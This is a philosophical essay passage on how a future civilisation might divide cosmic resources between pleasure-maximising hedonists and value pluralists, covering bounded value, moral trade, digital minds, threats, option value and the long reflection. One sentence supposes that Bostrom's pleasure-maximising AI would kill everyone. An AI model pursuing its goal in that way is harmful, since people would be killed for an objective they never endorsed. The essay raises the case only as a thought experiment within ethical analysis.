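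Even the amount is hard to define. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, points out that a minute can feel longer or shorter than it is, and that digital minds might experience time very differently from people. Suppose an hour at level 8 feels half as long as an hour at level 2. Then the share of experience at level 8 is 80 per cent by the clock but only two thirds by felt duration, and the average falls from 6.8 to 6. Two hedonists would have to choose a measure before they could agree on either the shares or the total.

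Perhaps the agreement should cover more than levels of feeling. It might say that 60 per cent of all experience should be delight in real friends, 20 per cent delight in work, and 20 per cent mild disappointment. This would rule out the illusory families, but a maximalist would have no reason to accept it unless it also produced the most happiness. The percentages also leave open how much experience there should be, since a single life could match them as well as a trillion lives could. People could add the number of lives, their differences and their history to the description, but they would then have to resolve the whole dispute before they could agree on it.

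People who believe emotions should fit the world may think the distribution already includes some of these details. In their view, a man's love for a program that feels nothing doesn't belong in the best distribution, even if the love feels like an 8 to him. But then they never really agreed with the maximalist, who accepted the same percentages for a different reason. Requiring emotions to fit their objects also would not settle the choice between 250 lives and 1,000, and engineers might meet the requirement easily by creating a thousand minds whose only interest was a real and very beautiful crystal.

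### When the conflict disappears

Two people with different values have no practical conflict if one of the futures they could bring about is at least as good as any other by both their standards. They may still disagree about why it is good. If no such future exists, at least one of them has to accept less than what they consider best.

This condition is easy to meet when the options differ only in their distribution of emotions. For example, a psychiatrist may be choosing between two treatments that affect a patient's moods but not her friendships, knowledge or lifespan. If everyone agrees on the best mix of moods, they can agree on the treatment.

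The conflict could also disappear if the happiest use of resources were also the best in other ways. If lives with real friends and knowledge took no more resources than engineered ones, a maximalist would be willing to fill the galaxy with them, and so would a pluralist who wanted as many such lives as possible. A value conservative wants to keep Venice, so she would agree with a maximalist only if no rearrangement of the city's matter could produce more happiness than leaving it alone. That is hard to believe if the civilisation can make hedonium.

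Finally, a hedonist and a pluralist could both have all they want before the resources run out if the hedonist wanted only a limited amount of happiness, but such a hedonist wouldn't be a maximalist. Suppose the hedonist stops caring about further happiness once there are 3,400 units of it, and the pluralist is satisfied with 100 lives that have real friendship and knowledge. Those lives use 400 of the 1,000 units of resources and contain 680 units of happiness. Adding 400 engineered lives would supply the remaining 2,720 and leave 200 units of resources that neither person cares about. A maximalist would want the spare resources too, and would object to the pluralist's 100 lives because the resources they use could have produced 2,040 more units of happiness.

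## Whether the future's resources can be divided between the two

A maximalist wants every galaxy, so no division can satisfy her completely. But she might get nearly all of them if a small part of the universe would give people on the preserving side almost everything they want. Whether a small part would be enough depends largely on how value grows with resources.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect at 20 billion. On a linear view, a future that uses x of them well achieves the fraction

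x / 20,000,000,000

of the value it could have had. On a bounded view, each galaxy adds less than the one before. A simple formula of this kind, chosen only for illustration, is

x / (x + 1)

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it.

| Galaxies used well | Share of possible value, linear view | Share of possible value, bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 billion | 50% |
| 9 | about 1 in 2.2 billion | 90% |
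| 99 | about 1 in 200 million | 99% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 99.99999999% |

Suppose people with this bounded view get 99 galaxies, a maximalist gets the rest, and neither sees any value in the other's share. The first group then has 99 per cent of the most value it could ever have, and the maximalist has lost about five billionths of hers. An even split would take away half of the value she could have had and give the first group less than one percentage point more.

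Both sides have even more reason to agree if they would otherwise fight. If each has an even chance of winning everything, each can expect 50 per cent of what they want, while the deal guarantees one side 99 per cent and the other 99.9999995 per cent.

A single planner who can't decide which orientation is right could use the same arithmetic. She might give each an even chance and reserve 99 galaxies as a hedge. How much weight each view should get is less clear. One method treats the best possible future as equally important on both views. Around the 1920s, astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, under this method, the discovery should have cut the weight of unbounded views in ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. They think the more plausible methods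 imply that more is at stake if an unbounded view is right. But even if the planner thinks a billion times as much is at stake on the linear view, she should still reserve three or four galaxies under the formula above.

### A reserve for humanity

The pleasure-maximising artificial intelligence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would probably kill everyone, because simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure. In a passage that Haggstrom (2014) quotes on his blog, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people would agree to convert everything into pleasure except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", which they would keep for their own needs. He points out that this would achieve nearly as much good "in fractional terms" as converting everything.

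A strict maximalist may object to reserving even one galaxy in 20 billion for other values. By the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, one star could run 10²⁵ minds at once, so a galaxy of a hundred billion stars could run 10³⁶. On the total view, the happiness of those minds matters just as much when billions of other galaxies are equally full. A maximalist with complete control would therefore have no reason to leave a reserve, unless she also cared about something besides the total. But if she needs other people's cooperation, she has an excellent reason to leave one, because giving up a galaxy is worthwhile if it raises her chance of getting the others by more than one in 20 billion.

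Shulman and Bostrom consider a harder case, in which the other claimants are digital minds with interests of their own. These minds might have superhuman moral status, or each might benefit far more from resources than a human can. Ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, but naively respecting them could be a disaster for humanity. Suppose a unit of energy does a digital mind 1,000 times as much good as it does a human. Sending every unit where it does the most good would leave humans with nothing. If humans kept one unit in every 10,000, the total benefit would fall by just under 0.01 per cent.

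This calculation suggests that giving humans a share would sacrifice little, but it doesn't show that humans are entitled to one. Keeping energy from digital minds that already exist deprives them, even though keeping it from hedonium that nobody has made yet deprives no one. Someone who thinks those minds matter more than humans would want a reason to make an exception for humans.

### Trading galaxies

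Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) proposes dividing resources through *moral trade*, an exchange that at least one party makes in order to improve the world. For instance, someone might pay to have a caged bird set free. Or Annie, who cares about recycling, might stop littering if Bob, who cares about litter, starts to recycle. In the essay's largest example, most people have fairly common-sense values and take the Milky Way, while a smaller group of total utilitarians takes every other galaxy. Each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine.

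The common-sense majority would still need a reason to sell. In the table, people who go from 10 billion galaxies to 99 lose about 1 per cent of what they want, so the maximalist has to offer them something worth more than that. Forethought lists several differences in what people want that would allow a bargain. Some people will care especially about our own solar system, rocky planets where they can live, or beautiful regions of space. Some will want resources soon, to benefit people now alive. A patient maximalist who wants only energy could give up the nearby stars, and the use of resources for the first few thousand years, in return for distant galaxies.

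The two sides might also share the same galaxies. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. Suppose these beings were 90 per cent as blissful and 90 per cent as wise as specialised beings would be. Filling the universe with them would give each side 90 per cent of what it wanted, whereas splitting the universe in half would give each side 50 per cent. The gain shrinks if wisdom takes up resources that could have produced bliss, as it did in the example of engineered and richer lives.

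Trade works much less well between two linear views. A pluralist who wants as much friendship as the universe can support values the last galaxy as highly as the maximalist does, so either would lose a lot by giving it up. Even two hedonists may have little to trade if they disagree about which experience is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best experiences differ this much, each hedonist may think the other is wasting most of her galaxies. Forethought makes a similar point about two people who both value worship but worship different gods. Either would find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with the other.

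People other than the maximalist may become hard to satisfy, even though few people today want a galaxy. Once they are millions of times richer, they may spend most of their wealth on whatever they never tire of. For some that will be helping other people. For others, Forethought suggests, it could be thousands of blissful copies of themselves, shrines to their own image, or a bigger galactic art installation than a rival has. Billionaires today give away only a small part of what their wealth could earn. Forethought estimates their total wealth at $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year, and their giving at about $50 billion. If many people come to want galaxies for selfish reasons, maximalists and preservers will both have to bargain with them, and the shares in the table will be much harder to get.

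### What most people would put in the reserve

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call *common-sense utopia*, which many people would happily accept. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and digital beings suffer very little.

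All this would fit in our solar system, leaving even the Milky Way mostly unused. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it is close to the best possible future, partly because of its size. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than this utopia for certain. They recognise that this seems fanatical, and that it is a reason to consider bounded views. Someone who already holds a bounded view can reject the comparison.

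There are doubts about the preserving side's share too. The people in this utopia might own digital workers who enjoy their work and never complain, and some will think owning such a being is wrong however content it is. Or the society might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Someone who cares about freedom and variety could find that her galaxy has neither in the form she wanted, even though everyone in it is happy.

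The limit on what people want could also rise. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare mostly-great futures, those with at least half the value of the best feasible one, to a mirage that recedes as travellers approach. People often think that one more thing would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and want something else. If a whole society did this, the inhabitants of the reserve might conclude after a thousand years that their ancestors had traded away 20 billion galaxies for far too little. Engineers could prevent this regret by making the inhabitants easier to please, but the inhabitants' contentment would then be poor evidence that the deal was fair.

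### Why the ceiling may not help in a large universe

The formula x / (x + 1) counts only galaxies that people from Earth use. Someone who thinks there is a ceiling on the value of the whole universe should also count whatever is good elsewhere. Suppose alien civilisations already have the equivalent of a trillion well-used galaxies. Then x starts at a trillion, and the next stretch of the curve is almost a straight line. Using 99 more galaxies well would add only about five billionths of what humanity could add by using all 20 billion. The share that satisfied the preserving side before would now be almost as inadequate as on a linear view.

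In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) proved that something similar happens to many theories on which value isn't a simple sum. They begin with ten billion people at welfare level 1, and compare raising them all to level 2 with creating many new people at level 1.5. The average view always favours the first option, because adding people at level 1.5 can never bring the average up to 2.

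Now suppose there are also 10²⁰ beings at level 0 whom neither choice affects. Raising the existing people adds ten billion units of welfare, while creating a trillion new people adds 1.5 trillion. The total number of beings hardly changes either way, so the average rises more if the new people exist. When the background population is large enough, the average view ranks options by

(Q − c) × N

where Q is the average welfare of the people who depend on the choice, N is their number, and c is the average welfare of the background. The formula V = Q × f(N), which caps what numbers can contribute, leads to the same rule.

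If most beings in the universe are small animals with short lives, c is probably close to zero and the rule is close to the total view. If most belong to advanced civilisations, c could be very high, and then adding merely happy people would make the universe worse. On this approach, whether humans should settle a galaxy might depend on how happy aliens are, even aliens they will never meet.

The result matters here only if the background is large compared with the population that humanity could create. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, or about 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 10³⁸ minds that Bostrom thought one supercluster could run at once. Past life on Earth is therefore too small a background to make bounded views linear about the division of galaxies. Aliens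 might be numerous enough, but nobody knows whether there are any. Tarsney and Thomas claim only a *prima facie* case that real background populations are large enough to matter. For views that use V = Q × f(N), they can give no general figure for how large the background must be.

The preserving side could reply that people should consider only what they can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can have perverse results. In their example, two planners each want the highest average welfare among everyone alive at or after the time of their own choice. The first planner can create one person at level 0, who will die before the second planner chooses, or one at level −1, who will still be alive then. The second planner can create three people at level 5 or one at level 6. If nobody else is alive, she will create the one at level 6. If the person at level −1 is alive, she will create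 the three at level 5, because that gives a higher average. The first planner prefers that outcome, so he creates the person at level −1. Both planners would have preferred the person at level 0 followed by the three at level 5 to this result.

Not everyone who wants to preserve values needs a theory about the whole universe. A woman who wants Venice to survive wouldn't want it less if aliens had fine cities too, and keeping Venice takes very little of the galaxy's resources. Her demands are limited because she cares about particular things. The size of the universe is therefore much less of a problem for value conservatives like her than for people who want their bounded view to rank all possible worlds impartially.

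### Goods that multiply

A small share might also fail because it lacks something essential. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to have any score between 0 and 1, and the scores are independent. The average score is then 0.5, but with five factors the expected value of the future is

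0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

Three quarters of these futures are worth less than about 0.034, while the best one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. A footnote in MacAskill (2025), part of the *Better Futures* collection that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, describes a future with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The scores average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

The expected value is this low because the model assumes that the scores are independent. But a society wise enough to get one thing right will probably get others right too. If all five scores were always equal, the expected value would be one sixth, more than five times as high. The two orientations also disagree about which factors belong in the product, and the model does not settle that.

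Whether a pluralist can accept the division depends on whether the scores are multiplied within each galaxy or across the whole universe. If they are multiplied within each galaxy and the results are then combined, the 99 reserved galaxies can be excellent whatever happens elsewhere, and the pluralist can accept the division. But suppose the scores are multiplied across the universe, and one factor is the share of all conscious beings who have friends. Hedonium in the remaining galaxies would make that share minuscule, and so would make the value of the whole future minuscule, including the reserve. The pluralist then can't accept the division. Judging each place separately seems more natural for friendship, since two friends in the Milky Way lose nothing when someone makes hedonium a billion light years away.

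### Objections to the other side's share

Some people on the preserving side will care about the distant galaxies anyway. An environmentalist who wants most of the cosmos left wild won't settle for one unspoiled galaxy, because the others also contain planets she thinks worth keeping. She values each additional wild galaxy almost as much as the last, so a maximalist would find it as hard to trade with her as with another maximalist.

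Suffering in the maximalist's share raises a different problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 of good and none of bad. Someone with a bounded view could subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, in which case the first future scores 9/10 and the second scores 5/6, or about 0.83. If she instead applies the formula to goods and bads separately, the first scores 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, well below the second, which still scores 0.83.

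Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate method more natural. Under the other method, a universe with a million galaxies of good and a million of bad would be worth nothing, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could make it mostly great. The separate method also has a startling result. If one star system's worth of good is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, one star system's worth of bad is enough to cancel it. MacAskill puts one star system's worth at one part in 10²² of the resources in the reachable universe.

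Anyone who accepts the separate method will want a say in how the maximalist builds hedonium, because even a tiny rate of painful errors across 20 billion galaxies could outweigh everything good in the reserve. The maximalist also dislikes pain, but she will tolerate some if removing it would mean losing enough pleasure to outweigh it. The two could agree on strict inspections, which would make her project slightly less efficient. Nobody knows whether engineers could ever reduce the error rate to one part in 10²².

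### Claims that nobody else can sell

A division between two sides can leave out the people who live in the places being divided. Suppose a maximalist wants one small inhabited planet and offers its neighbours a thousand galaxies for it. The future would be better by both her standards and the neighbours', but the neighbours have no right to trade the planet away. MacAskill notes that a person can believe that buying carbon offsets improves the world and still think it wrong. Similarly, someone might agree that the exchange has better results and still refuse to take part.

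A maximalist gives up almost nothing by respecting such claims when they cover only places where people already live, because our solar system is a negligible part of the resources within reach. The maximalist could have to give up more if every descendant had a claim to as much as the first settlers. With ten billion people around each star and a population that doubles every century, ten billion settlers would fill a hundred billion stars in about 3,700 years, ignoring travel time. People in a reserve of fixed size would have to limit births or give each generation less. The founders can promise not to ask for more, but they probably cannot promise this for people born 3,000 years later.

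Digital minds could multiply much faster than humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if these minds had full voting rights, they might soon be a large majority and have most of the control over how society is run. If they lived inside the reserve, they could lawfully vote to use it for something else. Denying them the vote might protect the founders' plans, but it would also deny equal standing to beings who may deserve it.

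### Whether an agreement would hold

Two groups that will spread across billions of light years need some reason to trust each other. Forethought is fairly optimistic about this, because superintelligent systems might be able to draw up unbreakable contracts and could find bargains that humans would miss, with very little effort. Such systems would help people who have already decided to trade, but the two groups would first have to build them and agree that they were reliable.

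Threats are more worrying. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over his resources. He is worse off than if he had never met her, whether or not he gives in. A maximalist is vulnerable to such threats, because someone could threaten to make dolorium in galaxies the maximalist doesn't control. Laws against extortion might help, but Forethought doubts that there is an objective line between threats and hard bargaining.

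Even a few carried-out threats could do great damage. MacAskill supposes that they use up 1 per cent of all resources. If good and bad count equally, the future loses two percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources could have produced and one for the harm they do instead. But if bad things count 100 times as much, there are 100 points of harm and 99 of good, so the future is worse than nothing. Forethought therefore thinks people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

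A division also requires that supporters of both views have some power. If a handful of people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will want a reserve, or none will want hedonium. Majority rule has a similar weakness, since a majority could ban an activity that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority. A constitution might guarantee small groups a share, which would take few resources when their wants are limited, based on the figures in the table. Forethought recommends aiming for this because a small fraction of resources could achieve a near-best future according to many easily satisfied views.

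Timing affects both what people will accept and who controls the resources. Today someone might gladly give up her claim to distant galaxies for a long, comfortable life, but once she has that life, she may want galaxies as much as anyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first wave of fast probes could permanently hold nearly everything within reach. MacAskill therefore imagines most of the bargaining happening before widespread settlement, when the parties can trade only claims to places that nobody has reached.

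## Whether to postpone the choice

Bargains like these suit people who have made up their minds, but many people haven't. Someone who finds both hedonism and pluralism plausible might want to leave the distant galaxies alone until she knows more, so for now she would vote with the environmentalist who wants them left alone forever.

But the environmentalist thinks wild planets have final value, while the undecided woman only follows a preserving policy. If someone convinced her that nothing but happiness matters, she would gladly turn the planets into hedonium. She might also keep less in the meantime. If engineers could record every detail of Venice and rebuild it later, she could let the city go without losing the option of having a Venice. Cohen would object, because he wanted to keep the particular things that already exist. If his view is one of those she is unsure about, she has to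 keep the original city.

### What the chance to learn is worth

*Option value* is the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information. Suppose a maximalist thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she is right and a 20 per cent chance that the pluralists are. To keep the sums simple, say that the future favoured by the correct view is worth 100 and the other is worth nothing. If she builds the bliss future today, its expected value is

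0.8 × 100 = 80

If she could find out for certain which view is right before building anything, she would get 100 either way. She should therefore wait if waiting would lose less than a fifth of the future's value.

Now suppose that waiting has only a probability q of giving her the answer, and that she will build the bliss future anyway if she learns nothing. Before any costs, waiting is worth

80 + 20q

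If q is 0.1, this comes to 82, and she shouldn't wait if it means losing more than about 2.4 per cent of the future's value. If q is zero, she gains nothing by waiting. She also gains nothing if she has no doubt to begin with, because she already expects 100.

The example assumes that the stakes are equal on both views. A maximalist might instead think that the bliss future would be worth 10,000 if she is right, while the varied future would be worth only 100 if she is wrong. Acting now is then worth 8,000 and learning the truth first is worth 8,020, so she should give up at most 0.25 per cent of the value to find out. If galaxies stay usable for a billion years, that still allows a delay of 2.5 million years.

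Waiting has this value only if choosing now would be hard to undo. Nobody could call back probes that travel at nearly the speed of light, or recover the energy that hedonium had used. An empty galaxy can still be filled with either hedonium or cities. Once it is filled, blissful beings might have a claim not to be dismantled to make room for cities, and people living in cities would certainly have a claim not to be replaced with hedonium.

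Even someone certain of hedonism has things to find out. Forethought points out that two classical utilitarians could disagree about what pleasure is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. A maximalist who starts too early could therefore fill the universe with the wrong kind of experience.

### Proposals for delay

The best-known proposal is the *long reflection*, which MacAskill described in a 2018 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces part of it. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then, instead of settling the stars, perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable. Because humanity might last for billions of years, MacAskill compared this to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. He wanted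 people to commit to as little as possible in the meantime, even about how to do moral philosophy. He thought they might settle on a compromise, with part of civilisation pursuing art and flourishing and large parts devoted to "pure bliss".

Toby Ord made the long reflection the second of three phases in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security* explains that humanity would first reach a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, then reflect, and then achieve its potential. The economist Robin Hanson opposes the idea. His post *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* quotes suggested lengths ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years MacAskill gave in another interview.

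More recent versions of the proposal are shorter. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post, reports that Ord never meant his proposal to be exact, and accepts that people won't freeze progress for a thousand years. It argues that future technology could fit more than a thousand years of human thinking into a few years. One of its examples shows why a maximalist might want that thinking done first. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, and subtracts value if it is below. If the threshold is 1, a trillion lives at level 0.5 are worth half a trillion on the total view but minus half a trillion on the critical-level view, so filling the galaxies with barely happy minds might be worse than leaving them empty.

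MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, which he sets out in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A *viatopia* is a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager may not know what she wants to do with her life but still know that a good education will keep her options open. Similarly, a society could avoid war, gain knowledge and wealth, and keep many futures possible before knowing which one it wants. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but a viatopia needn't last long.

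A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society with at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Suppose a society is equally likely to end up with the bliss future or the varied future, and each side thinks its own future is the best feasible outcome and the other's is worthless. Both sides would count this society as a viatopia, but only just, and if the odds moved either way, one side would say it no longer qualified. So the two sides can agree to aim for a viatopia and still disagree about whether they have reached one.

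### Whether reflection would bring agreement

In 2018, MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there was one. If they didn't, he would become more doubtful that one existed. By 2025, Forethought considered it unlikely that most people would come to accept the right view and act on it.

People with very different values agree on a lot today, partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal. But once everyone has all the health and wealth they can use, hedonists and people who think wellbeing is getting what you want will aim for different things. Forethought suggests that a life designed for pleasure might resemble uniform bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

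Some of today's agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Few people have reflected much on their values yet, and their views may diverge as they do. Forethought compares them to walkers who set off in different directions from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

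Many societies have moved towards similar views on slavery, democracy and the rights of women. This might be because people converge on the truth, but it might also be because industrial economies favour liberal values, or because sharing values made trade easier and war less likely. Neither of the last two causes would necessarily lead people to agree about what to do with a galaxy.

Whether there are moral facts independent of what people want also matters. If there are, good arguments might lead people towards them, but the facts might be so strange that people refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If there are no such facts, Forethought sees little reason to expect people who start with different intuitions to reach the same theory of wellbeing or the same way of weighing goods against each other.

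This is a good argument against expecting precise agreement, but the dispute between the orientations begins with the simpler question of whether happiness is the only good. People could all come to reject hedonism and still disagree about which other goods matter most. But agreeing on pluralism wouldn't settle what to build, since a pluralist who gives friendship only a little weight may still choose hedonium.

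People who want to do whatever is best are also more likely to agree than people who are loyal to something in particular. A conservative who loves Venice already accepts that something better could replace it, so proving that hedonium is better wouldn't change her mind. In a similar example from Forethought, you might suspect that after ages of reflection you would find no good reason to put your partner's interests above anyone else's, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

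### Which side reflection might favour

Maximalists have some reason to hope that delay would favour their view. Forethought thinks it plausible that reflection would make people more likely to adopt linear views and to care as much about the distant future as about the present. People with such views may also save more and have more children, so their share of wealth and population could grow without their persuading anyone. And if Rawlette is right that people feel the goodness of pleasure directly, more experience of intense pleasure might make more of them hedonists. None of this guarantees that the future would be devoted to happiness, because patient people may want ever more of something else, such as temples to their god.

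Pluralists can answer that reflection should remove simple errors, and that hedonism may be one of them. Most people judge that knowledge and friendship matter apart from how they make us feel, and longer reflection might only make them surer. MacAskill gives pluralists some support. If different kinds of beings wouldn't converge on the same values, he expects his own values after reflection to be closer to today's common sense and less concerned with using the whole cosmos.

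MacAskill has suggested creating new experiences to inform moral thinking, and this might help. A volunteer could spend a month in a state close to hedonium and report back. But the bliss might change her so much that she could no longer judge impartially. In the survey by Adler and colleagues, happier people were already more likely to choose happy lives. A volunteer who spent the month studying astronomy with close friends might be just as biased the other way.

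Long debate could also make people's values worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether societies that had been lucky enough to abolish slavery might lose such gains over a thousand years, if moral change is a random walk. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't random in general, because many forces shape what people believe. That is reassuring only if enough of those forces favour better arguments, not just views that spread easily.

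### The price of waiting

On a linear view, every year of delay means fewer happy lives, though the loss from a short delay is small compared with the risk of losing everything. The greater danger is a catastrophe during the wait. An annual chance of one in a million adds up to a risk of about 1 per cent over 10,000 years of reflection, and an annual chance of one in 10,000 adds up to about 63 per cent. This is why MacAskill and Ord put safety first. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* proposed reflecting and expanding at the same time, partly because of this danger and partly because long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them in practice. Small settlements could provide such tests, but sending out a wave of probes that nobody could recall would decide the question without testing it.

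The idea that descendants can make the choice later has a further weakness. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, points out that the worst futures will probably come from events that pass a point of no return before careful, reflective people are in charge, rather than from such people choosing badly. He was writing about preventing suffering, but a maximalist or a pluralist could have the same worry. In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, Rozendal (2019) also calls option value "neither clearly positive, nor big".

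That point of no return could come soon. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses *lock-in* for events that make certain values, institutions or distributions of power effectively permanent. Its main example is the creation of artificial general intelligence, especially if humans hand over control to it. Decisions about a world government, the rights of digital beings or the ownership of space might then become permanent. An early law that gave digital minds no rights could shape both futures long before anyone had finished reflecting on them.

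Even measures that make a long reflection safe could lock in some features of the future. Forethought imagines a world government that would cut the risk of terrorists causing extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but permanently reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent because it was authoritarian and allowed less diversity. Creating it would lower the expected value of the future from 99 per cent of what it could be to 95 per cent.

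Hanson thinks a long reflection would require something like this government. Within a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, so preventing all such changes for centuries would take very intrusive control. People would get used to a static world of debate and might come to think it ideal. If a small group could veto any proposal to end the reflection, it might go on forever. Hanson accepts that people could perhaps slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A ban on launching interstellar probes would be much less intrusive than a ban on all irreversible change, though it would still have to apply to everyone able to build a probe.

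If reflection never ended, the maximalist would lose nearly everything, because almost all the happiness she wants depends on other galaxies, while many people on the preserving side would lose very little. *Why viatopia is important* quotes MacAskill's earlier description of viatopia as a society where many moral points of view can flourish, which sounds a lot like the varied future they want. One reader of the newsletter version suggested that society should keep its options open forever.

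A maximalist who agrees to wait will therefore want to know when the wait will end. Forethought suggests temporarily banning space settlement and requiring governments to reauthorise major treaties. If the ban expired unless governments renewed it, people who wanted to keep the galaxies empty would have to win the argument again each time, but if it lasted until governments voted to end it, the maximalist would have to win that vote.
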